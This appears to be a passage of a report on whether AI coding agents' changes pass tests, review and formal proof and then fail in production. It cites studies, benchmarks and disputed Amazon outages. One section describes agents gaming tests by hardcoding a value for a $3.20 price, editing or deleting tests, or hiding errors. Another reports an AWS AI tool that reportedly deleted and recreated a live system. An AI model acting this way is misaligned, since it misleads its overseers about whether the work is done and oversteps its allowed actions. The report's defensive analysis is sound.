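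A team can estimate its own *e* by fully verifying a random sample of agents' changes before the usual checks. If it verifies 100 changes and finds defects in 10, its best estimate is 10%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 18%. If agents make 100 changes a month and the checks catch 80% of defective ones, that range means about 1 to 3.5 defective changes would escape each month. To narrow the estimate to within two percentage points, the team would have to verify nearly 900 changes.

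An average over all changes can hide a high failure rate on one kind of work, as with the agent that failed on every change involving tax. The team should therefore measure the riskier kinds of work separately, although small samples make those estimates imprecise. If ten tax changes out of ten are correct, the true failure rate for tax changes could still be as high as 26%. The estimates also go out of date when the team switches to a new model or gives the agent harder work. Both now happen several times a year, so a team that merges only a few dozen changes a month may never have a precise error rate for the model it is using.

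## What tests, code review and proof catch

Most projects run several checks in turn, so the earlier formula needs a catch rate for each one. The share of all changes that carry a defect to users is then

*e* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × …

As before, *e* is the share of submitted changes that contain a defect. Each *c* is the share of defective changes that one check catches, out of those that reach it.

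Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes and 200 of them (20%) are defective. Tests catch 70% of the defective changes, which leaves 60. A reviewer catches half of those, so 30 defective changes, or 3% of all changes submitted, pass both checks.

The reviewer's 50% has to apply to the defects that the tests missed, which are often harder to see. Suppose the same reviewer would find 100 of the 200 defective changes without tests, but the tests catch 88 of those 100. The reviewer then finds only 12 of the remaining 60, or 20%, and 48 defective changes escape, or 4.8% of all changes. When two checks tend to miss the same defects, they remove fewer together than you would expect from their separate catch rates.

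### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often code changes that pass automated tests would satisfy the people who maintain the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score fixes for 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Four active maintainers of three of those projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, released between 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the tests.

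The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged. They didn't know which changes came from models. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 50%.

On this adjusted scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness, METR estimates that they would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests.

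The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing changes turned out not to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in code quality.

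Bad style isn't a defect, so the share of test-passing changes that were wrong must be lower than half. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that shows the difference. A C++ project wanted a single function to print all its warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to write to a log file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The project's maintainer counted this as a reason not to merge.

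LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) quotes Simon Ritter of Azul, a Java platform company, who thinks many of the quality complaints are matters of personal opinion. Ritter also suggests that some rejections are a sign of too few tests. Both explanations are plausible, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted.

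METR doesn't treat its result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and couldn't revise it after feedback, as human contributors usually can. The human changes had already been through that process, which gave them an advantage. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The study covers one agent setup and no model released after 2025.

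The nearest thing to a replication with newer models comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. Programs and language models then apply the criteria. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the others score according to how many criteria they meet. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions met every essential criterion.

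These tasks are deliberately hard, so scores on them are weak evidence about routine work. One criterion is still relevant to it, which is whether an agent asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in similar code nearby, as a thorough programmer would. In the online shop, an agent might correct the rounding at checkout but leave the same error in the refund calculation. A test of the checkout would pass, but customers who returned a $3.20 item would get the wrong amount of tax back.

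### When an agent writes its own tests

A test compares a program's output with an expected answer, so whoever writes the test has to know the right answer. In the earlier example, the shop's accountant had agreed to round tax once per order, but an agent rounded it for each item. If that agent also writes a test with ten items at 32 cents, the test's expected answer will be 20 cents of tax instead of 16, and the code will pass. If a programmer later corrects the rounding, the test will fail, and the correction may be mistaken for a bug.

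Some tests don't check the code's result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, and found that 80.2% contained weak checks of the result or no explicit check. A test of this kind might run a tax calculation and pass as long as nothing crashes, even if the amount is wrong. The figure counts changes to individual files, and a pull request can contain several, so the share of pull requests without a proper check may be lower.

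*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make programs faster. Some of the merged fixes came with tests, but in most cases those tests also passed on the original, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix worked. Of 30 merged fixes, nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. Nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs their tests didn't cover.

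A simple precaution is to run the new test on the old code, where it should fail. FrontierCode automatically runs this check on agent-written tests. The check removes tests that pass even without the change, but it can't detect a test based on a misunderstanding. For example, the shop's original code rounds 1.6 cents of tax to zero, so it charges no tax on the ten 32-cent items. The agent's test expects 20 cents, so it fails on the old code and passes on the new code, even though the new code is also wrong.

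An agent can also try to pass the tests instead of doing the task. Suppose a team gives it a failing test that expects 16 cents of tax on a $3.20 item. The agent could add code that returns 0.16 whenever the price is 3.20. The test would pass, but the tax on other prices would still be wrong. The agent could also change the test's expected answer, delete the test, or hide the error message that made the test fail.

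This kind of behaviour makes past catch rates misleading. A test suite that catches 70% of honest mistakes may catch almost none of the defects in code that an agent tailored to those tests. To prepare for this, Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, and asked Devin to look for further tricks. Ordinary teams can keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them, to check the code on inputs the agent wasn't told about.

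### What human reviewers find

Steve McConnell's 2004 handbook *Code Complete* gives typical defect detection rates of 25% for informal code review and 30% for unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Formal inspections, in which several people prepare and then meet to go through the code, typically find about 60%. If unit tests and informal review caught defects independently, together they would miss 52.5% of them (0.7 × 0.75). These rates come from human-written code and older tools, but they show that using both checks doesn't guarantee that a project removes most of its defects.

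Much of what reviewers find has little to do with failures. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), most of the problems that programmers fix during review affect how easily people can change the code later. Review therefore usefully complements tests, which don't measure readability. But a long list of review comments is poor evidence that someone has checked whether the program gives correct answers.

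Larger changes get less attention per file. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects, each of which changed more than one file. Every additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If a file has an even chance of a comment, adding ten more files to the pull request lowers that chance to about 29%:

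odds = 1 × (1 − 0.087)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, and 0.40 / 1.40 ≈ 29%.

Review tools such as GitHub normally list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. So reviewers may be more likely to miss a defect in the shop's "tax" file than the same defect in its "checkout" file.

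In the same data, files from pull requests with around ten files were the least likely to appear in later bug fixes, while files from very small and very large pull requests were more likely to. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix. But the measure is crude. More than half of all files later appeared in a bug fix, and many of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the change under review. Earlier studies gave more direct support for keeping changes small, and *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes one programmer who couldn't review more than 50 lines well.

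The number of changes also matters. A reviewer with ten hours a week for 40 changes can spend 15 minutes on each. If agents raise the number to 240, that falls to two and a half minutes. In the formula, *N* has risen sixfold and the reviewer's catch rate has probably fallen. Some changes then get no review. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes by agents and found that 17.3% had been inactive for a long time.

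Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code than with human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. About 65% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained after a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

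It isn't clear that developers act on their caution about AI-written code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code corrections labelled as written by either a person or AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but complexity did. Developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was harder to follow. Making changes shorter and simpler may therefore help more than adding a warning label.

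Reviewers may also miss that an agent has rewritten code the project already had. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared each new function in 617 pull requests with the project's existing functions. It used a model to score how similar two functions are in what they do, even if their wording differs, and recorded the closest match in each pull request. These matches had an average similarity score of 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people.

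Despite this redundancy, reviewers' comments on agents' work were more often neutral or positive, and less often angry or disgusted, than their comments on human work. Huang and colleagues suspect that code that looks right makes reviewers less watchful. Alternatively, people may not bother to get angry with a program. The redundancy scores come from a single project, and the software that classified the emotions was trained on general English, not technical discussions.

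Redundant code often works when it is first added but causes problems later, for example when a shop's software has two functions that calculate tax and someone corrects only one. A reviewer who reads only the lines that add the second function can't see the first.

Reviewers also cannot easily tell which changes will cause trouble. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the merged agent pull requests that later needed a fix had looked nearly the same at merge time as those that did not.

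### What AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can read every change within minutes, so it might make up for the shortage of human attention. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI review systems on 174 real defects from 11 open-source Python projects. For each defect, every system reviewed the pull request that introduced it, and three language models judged whether any of the system's comments identified the defect.

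The best systems found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team could easily be pleased with such a reviewer's comments and not realise how many defects it misses.

A catch rate of one third is valuable because the projects had merged all of these pull requests, so every defect had already got past whatever tests and human review the project used. The result is therefore close to the rate used in the formula, which is the catch rate among defects that earlier checks missed. The best systems also did better on serious defects. One built on GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium ones.

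The figure could also be too high for other reasons. Pereira and colleagues kept only defects that a language model judged detectable from the code, and the fixes were public, so the reviewing models may have seen some of them in training. Newer models would probably find more defects. For the systems they tested, the researchers recommend using AI to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged.

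AI reviewers also reject correct code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six of them judged whether benchmark programs were correct. They rejected 10.6% of the correct programs with a simple prompt, and 16.0% when the prompt also asked for explanations and fixes. They wrongly accepted only about 1% of programs.

The two studies set AI reviewers different tasks, so their miss rates are not directly comparable. The benchmark reviewers only had to say whether a program was correct, while those in CR-Bench had to point to a particular defect in a larger change. False alarm rates also depend on the setup. An earlier study reported that AI reviewers given the simple prompt rejected 41.9% of correct programs. The six newer reviewers rejected 14.9% of the same programs.

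False alarms matter because most changes are sound. In the example with 1,000 changes, 860 reach review after the tests, and 60 of those are defective. An AI reviewer that finds a third of the defects and rejects 10.6% of the sound changes would flag 20 defective changes and about 85 sound ones. Fewer than one in five of its warnings would be right, and it would pass 40 defective changes. If a human then reviewed all the changes the AI passed and caught 20% of the remaining defects, 32 defective changes would remain undetected, or 3.2% of the original 1,000.

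Giving an AI reviewer more code to read doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 350 pull requests in which human engineers had pointed out problems. When the reviewers received whole files as well as the changed lines, they became worse at finding problems that depended on the surrounding code.

These results don't establish how well a model reviews its own work, because the defects in CR-Bench came from older pull requests written by people. A model that interprets the shop's request as "round each item" will probably approve code that rounds each item. In METR's data, models usually got the same result when they repeated a task, which gives some reason to expect them to repeat mistakes in review too. A team could measure this by collecting defects that its agent has made, then comparing how many the same model and a different model find.

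### What a proof guarantees

A proof can cover inputs that no test tries. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as having three parts: the code, a formal specification of what the code must do, and a proof that the code meets it. A model can write all three. A separate program, the *verifier*, checks the proof by fixed rules, so this check doesn't depend on trusting the model.

Relying on a proof requires trusting the verifier. In Lean, a small core program makes the final check on each proof, and *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) gives this as a reason for using Lean with models that may produce strange proofs. Dafny and Verus, two other systems for writing verified programs, use automatic solvers that work out much of the proof. This saves effort, but users have to trust larger and more complicated software.

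Models have become good at completing proofs when someone else supplies the program and the specification. In DafnyBench, a set of 782 such tasks, the model has to add the hints that the verifier needs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, succeeded on 68% of the tasks when the benchmark came out. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

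Success rates are lower when a model has to write the code as well. The table shows results from two benchmarks that start from a formal specification. The larger has more than 12,000 problems, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) counts a problem as solved if any of several models solved it. The smaller, AlgoVeri, has the same 77 tasks in all three languages.

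| Language | Larger benchmark, models pooled | AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 7.8% |

Better methods can raise these numbers quickly. Goedel-Code-Prover, which splits proofs into smaller steps, reached 62.3% on the AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. But proof still lags behind testing. In *WybeCoder* (2026), the share of problems where a model's code passed the tests approached 100%, while the share with a complete proof rose much more slowly. All these results come from models older than the best ones of late 2026, so current rates are probably higher.

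Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Suppose someone wants a program that returns the largest number in a list. The table shows three possible specifications, each with a program that a verifier could prove correct.

| Specification | A program that satisfies it | Result for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Always return 0 | 0 |
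| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Add up the numbers, ignoring minus signs | 15 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list, and is in the list | Return the largest number | 7 |

The weakest specifications are in *Verified but Vacuous*, a study of what models prove in practice. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an existing method on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but almost 95% of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed only more basic properties, such as that the program would eventually finish.

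A headline figure of "99.1% verified" would therefore have been almost no evidence of whether the answers were right. Vempaty and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the original method, whose examples for the model also lacked such statements.

The researchers then tried a stricter method of their own, in which every proof had to refer to a separately written specification. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the specification and the code. Of the programs that passed, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. The researchers caution that a weak specification may not explain every failure, but the result shows how a model that misunderstands a problem can make the same mistake in the specification and the code, then prove that the two match.

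On the harder benchmark, only 7.8% of the method's attempts produced a program that had a proof and passed the hidden tests.

One way to find a weak specification is to test it with wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7, a specification that accepts 0 or 15 is too weak. This still requires a person who knows the right answer. If a specification wrongly requires a shop to round tax for each item, these tests won't reveal the mistake until someone asks the accountant how to round it.

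### Whether ordinary checks remove most errors

Premise 3 is that the checks projects already run remove most of the errors in agents' routine changes. This is probably true in projects that have thorough tests the agent didn't write and reviewers with enough time to read each change. For example, if 10 in 100 changes are defective and tests catch 70% of those, 3 remain. If an AI reviewer then catches a third of those 3 and a human reviewer catches 20% of the rest, 1.6 defective changes escape, so the three checks together catch 84%.

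If another project has weak tests that catch 30% of defective changes and a hurried reviewer who catches 10% of the rest, 6.3 of the 10 get through. Both projects could say they test and review every change. These catch rates are illustrative, because none of these studies followed one set of agents' changes through all the checks and counted what each check removed.

Tests and code review are weakest against silent failures, which escape any test that doesn't check the answer and are easy for a hurried reviewer to miss. When a single model writes the code, the tests and the review, adding another check by the same model may not remove many more defects.

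A team can estimate its catch rate by comparing what two checks find. Suppose tests find 20 defective changes in a batch, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the test results finds 15, including 10 that the tests also found. The reviewer found half of the defective changes that the tests found. If the reviewer also found half of all the defective changes, the batch contained 30. The two checks found 25 between them, so about five escaped.

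That estimate assumes that the checks are independent. If they tend to miss the same defects, they will also tend to find the same ones, and the estimate will be too low. With 14 defects in common instead of 10, the formula gives a total of about 21, which is the number the two checks found between them. The team would conclude that it had found almost every defect, even if both checks had missed many.

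A team can estimate what share of defects its checks catch by planting a known number in the code and counting how many are caught. The planted defects have to resemble the ones that agents introduce, because checks that catch every call to a missing function may still miss a misunderstood tax rule.

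## Defects and outages after AI-written code is merged

Premise 4 is about the defects that remain after a project's checks. Researchers have compared these defects in agents' code and human code from the same projects by following both for months after merging. Companies have also had outages that staff, reporters or commentators blamed on AI.

### How researchers follow merged code

Git, which most repositories use to record versions, can show which commit last changed each line of a file. For each line that a pull request added, researchers search later commits for the first one that changes or deletes it.

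A program that tracks code by line number can record changes that never happened. If an agent writes a tax calculation on line 40 and a colleague later adds a line at the top of the file, the calculation moves to line 41 and the program records a change. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked about 300 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the changes recorded by such a program are real, compared with 99% for a program that follows each line as it moves.

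Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, so researchers compare rates of change instead of average lifetimes. A *hazard ratio* is the rate at which agents' lines change divided by the rate for human lines, counting only lines that nobody has changed yet. If 10 of every 1,000 such human lines change in a week, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that 15 of every 1,000 such agent lines do, and a ratio of 0.8 means that 8 do. If the 95% range around a ratio includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

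At these weekly rates, 41% of the human lines and 54% of the agent lines would change within a year. That is about a third more, so a hazard ratio of 1.5 doesn't mean that 50% more lines will have changed by the end of a study.

A changed line is also only a rough sign of a defect, because programmers change correct code to add features, rename things or tidy the layout. Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about one in four of the commits that changed the lines they followed fixed a defect, and the share was similar for agent and human code. One commit in their data restyled 128 lines written by the agent Devin to satisfy an automatic style check.

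A later bug fix in the same file is often unrelated to the original change. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 4,505 merged pull requests by agents for 30 days. A later fix touched one of the same files in 22.9% of cases, but corrected the agent's own change in only 4.5%.

Unchanged lines can contain defects too. The shop's rounding line could stay in place for years if no customer complained about the tax.

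### Whether agents' code lasts as long as human code

Earlier studies disagreed about how long agent-written code lasts. To find out how much of the disagreement came from the studies' methods, Rahman and colleagues analysed one set of code in 88 ways. It consisted of 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. Agents wrote 1,470 of the pull requests and people wrote 1,332. The projects merged them between December 2024 and July 2025, and the researchers tracked the lines until the end of 2025.

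The analyses differed in how they tracked lines and what they counted as a change. Some weighted every line equally, while others weighted every pull request or block of lines equally. Half compared agent and human code across all the repositories, and the other half compared them only within the same repository.

The researchers separated Devin, which developers give whole tasks, from GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees. The table shows how many of the 88 analyses had each result.

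| Agent code | Compared with human code in | Lasted longer | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | All repositories | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised agents | The same repository | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin | All repositories | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin | The same repository | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Code from supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. In both kinds of comparison, fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave as many results in which the agents' code lasted longer.

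Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories. The results for the other three agents were too uncertain to show a difference. Supervised agents also wrote more new files and tests, which tend to last, but adjusting for this changed the estimates only slightly.

Code that lasts longer isn't necessarily better. Developers may leave an agent's code alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

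Devin's result depends on how the code is weighted. If every line counts equally, its hazard ratio across all repositories is 0.90, which suggests that its code lasts slightly longer than human code. The ratio is 1.19 if every pull request counts equally and 1.56 if every block of lines does. Most of the difference comes from one pull request, which contains 42% of Devin's lines and has hardly been changed since.

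How researchers calculate uncertainty matters even more. A commit that restyles 128 lines produces 128 changes from one decision, so treating them as independent greatly overstates the evidence. Under that assumption, 15 of the 22 analyses across all repositories found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 found this, which is no more than chance would produce.

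The 22 results of "no clear difference" within the same repository are weak evidence that Devin matches people. Only 31 repositories contained code from both Devin and people, so the researchers could have reliably detected only differences of about threefold or more.

The choice of which lines to count can also distort results. About 205,000 of the original lines were in third-party code copied into a repository or in files generated by tools. Nearly all of these lines came from human pull requests, and most were in one file. With them included, 46.5% of the lines from human pull requests changed during the study. Without them and a few thousand other generated lines, 25.0% did, compared with 20.1% for supervised agents and 21.5% for Devin. A company that compares its own agents' code with its programmers' code could easily make the mistake of counting copied and generated lines.

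### Whether agents' code needs more fixes

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked when and why lines of agent and human code changed in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, agents' lines changed at about the same rate as human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines had a higher rate of corrective changes, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reversals of earlier changes (hazard ratio 1.49, 95% interval 1.05 to 2.12).

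The absolute difference is small. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

That result depends on correctly identifying which commits are fixes. Xia and Miller's program first checked file types and the wording of commit messages, and used a language model only for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data. When they identified fixes mainly by keywords, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68, so agents' code seemed to need fewer fixes. When they used language models to read the commits instead, the ratio was 1.37. Neither result was statistically significant.

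Keyword rules could misclassify changes if agents describe their work differently from people. In Rahman and colleagues' data, keyword rules classed 47% of agents' changes to existing code as corrective, compared with 33% of people's. The language models classed a smaller share of agents' changes than of people's as corrective. In Xia and Miller's study, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, so if agents tend to write "fix" in commit messages, their code could look worse than it is.

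Still, this objection isn't decisive, because Xia and Miller's classifier agreed almost perfectly with a person's labels on 100 commits, while Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules agreed with human labels only fairly well. Xia and Miller also studied newer code.

*Who Finishes the Job?* measures how often a later pull request fixed a specific earlier one. A language model judged nearly all the possible pairs, and a person who rechecked a sample confirmed 90% of the fixes the model had identified in it. Of 2,012 merged agent pull requests, 3.68% needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones from the same period. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

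At those rates, 1,000 merged pull requests would need about 37 fixes if agents wrote them and 23 if people did. Some of the extra fixes may complete work that an agent delivered in stages. Rahman and colleagues found that 14 of the 20 cases they examined in which Devin changed its own code continued the original job or a series of similar jobs. However, both rates exclude defects that took more than a month to find.

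In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the code made 70% of the verified fixes. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of the commits that changed agents' code, but most of those commits added features or did other work that wasn't a fix, so the two results are compatible.

### What scans and defect records add

Automatic scans can find some defects before they cause a failure. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used the scanner SonarQube to check Python projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes by five AI agents were merged. Codex had written 949 of the fixes. SonarQube reported 1,190 new issues, but 1,059 were "code smells", such as repeated text or needlessly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain. Only 48 were bugs, so at most 4% of the fixes introduced a bug that the scanner could recognise.

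There were few bugs, but the scanner gave 41 of the 48 its highest severity rating. Nearly half were function calls with the wrong number of inputs. In Python, this mistake normally stops the program as soon as the line runs, so it is easy to notice.

The agents' totals differed widely, but most of the differences disappeared after Cynthia and colleagues adjusted for the size of the changes. They had no human-written fixes for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether people would have introduced fewer bugs.

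A company's own defect records can include mistakes that no scanner would recognise. *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Chinese carmaker that had adopted an assistant similar to Copilot. It used a *difference-in-differences* design, comparing the change over time among those who adopted the tool with the change among those who didn't. Adoption brought no statistically significant fall in defect density, and the defects that occurred were more severe.

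Asking the AI assistant questions in a chat was associated with more defects, and letting it complete lines of code was associated with fewer. The defects were more severe in both cases.

For code completion, severity could have risen partly because the assistant prevented mostly minor defects. Suppose a team's code has eight minor defects and two serious ones, and the assistant prevents four of the minor ones. The share of serious defects rises from 20% to 33%, although there are still only two. This can't explain the results for chat, where the number of defects rose as well. The rise in severity matters for premise 4 because a team's defects could do more harm even if their number stayed the same. But the carmaker used an assistant rather than agents that write complete pull requests.

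In December 2025, the AI code review company CodeRabbit reported that AI-written pull requests have 1.7 times as many issues as human ones, a figure that has been widely quoted. It compared 470 open-source pull requests and counted an average of 10.8 issues per pull request in the 320 with signs of AI authorship and 6.5 in the other 150. CodeRabbit benefits if companies worry about AI-written code, so its method deserves a close look.

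It classified pull requests as AI-co-written if they showed signs of AI use and assumed that people had written the rest. Some pull requests in the "human" group may therefore have contained AI-written code, which would probably make the measured gap too small. Rahman and colleagues found signs of AI use in an estimated 5.5% of the pull requests labeled as human in their own dataset.

Other weaknesses in the comparison could have exaggerated the gap. CodeRabbit compared issues per pull request without matching the two groups by size, project or type of task. If the AI-written pull requests were 1.7 times as long as the human-written ones, the two groups would have had the same number of issues per line. The count also included readability and style problems, which may never cause a failure.

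Most importantly for premise 4, CodeRabbit counted issues that a reviewer could raise, which a project may correct before merging. Its figure is therefore better evidence of the share of submitted changes that are defective than of the defects that remain after merging.

### Outages blamed on AI

On 5 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website lost access to checkout, prices and account information for about six hours. The reported loss was 6.3 million orders (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). The outage was one of four severe incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

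Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, quotes a briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, for a meeting about Amazon's recent incidents. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. CNBC obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of Amazon's online shop.

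Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers didn't need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.

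Amazon called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one engineering error spread further than it should have. The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause, since the outdated page, the tool's advice, the engineer's decision and the weak safeguard all seem to have contributed. Amazon has a reason to play down the tool's part because it sells AI coding tools. But the deleted line shows only that someone at Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, and Amazon's account is more specific than that line.

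A similar dispute arose over a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that the outage lasted 13 hours. The article says that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and that AWS required a colleague's review only after the incidents. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It said the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions.

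Neither case is a confirmed example of AI-written code passing its checks and then failing. In the first, an engineer acted on bad advice, and in the second, the reported problem was an agent's permissions. Code review might not have prevented either, since the mistakes may never have been in a pull request.

Woodruff counted seven organisations that had major outages within five days in November 2026. *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026) blames companies for replacing experienced developers with code from language models. The explanations published so far don't support a single cause of that kind. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect from July and said AI had nothing to do with it. US flights stopped for several hours on 13 November, and *Why is Everything Breaking?* (Hanna and Muldowney) reports that the stoppage was eventually blamed on newly installed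 fibre-optic cable.

Even a confirmed list of outages from AI-written code would need to be compared with the share of code that AI writes. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code. If that code were as reliable as human code, it would cause about three quarters of the failures from new code. Outages from AI-written code should therefore increase as models write more code, even if their error rate stays the same.

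### Why surveys don't give a failure rate

Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. More than nine in ten said serious defects, poorly optimised code or faults that tests missed had reached users.

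The 81% counts companies with at least one incident, so it depends heavily on how many changes each company makes. Suppose every company merged *n* AI-written changes in those six months, and each change had the same independent chance *p* of causing an incident. Then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.81.

| AI-written changes per company in six months | Chance that one change causes an incident |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 60 |
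| 1,000 | About 1 in 600 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 6,000 |

The same survey result is therefore consistent with failure rates that differ a hundredfold. A company that merged 10,000 changes and had one brief incident counts the same as one that merged 100 and had several severe ones.

The figure also has no baseline for human-written code. Most large companies would probably report at least one incident linked to human-written code in six months. The respondents all came from large companies with complex, critical software, so they don't represent ordinary software. Each respondent also had to decide what counted as "linked to", and Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times shows how far two accounts of the same incidents can differ.

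Other answers in Undo's survey are more useful, although they are still managers' estimates. Respondents said their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reaches users before the team fully understands it. Code that nobody understands takes longer to repair when it fails, so the same number of defects could cause longer outages.

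### More changes mean more failures

Suppose the online shop merges 50 changes a week and 3% of them cause a failure, for an average of 1.5 failures a week. If agents help it merge 100 changes a week at the same failure rate, the average doubles to three. Customers can't see how many changes the team made, so they only notice that the shop fails more often.

The shop's error budget stays at 3,000 failed requests in four weeks, however many changes it merges. If an average failure causes 400 failed requests, the shop can have seven failures in that period without exceeding the budget.

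| | 50 changes a week | 100 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures in four weeks | 6 | 12 |
| Average failed requests | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Chance of exceeding the budget | About 25% | About 90% |

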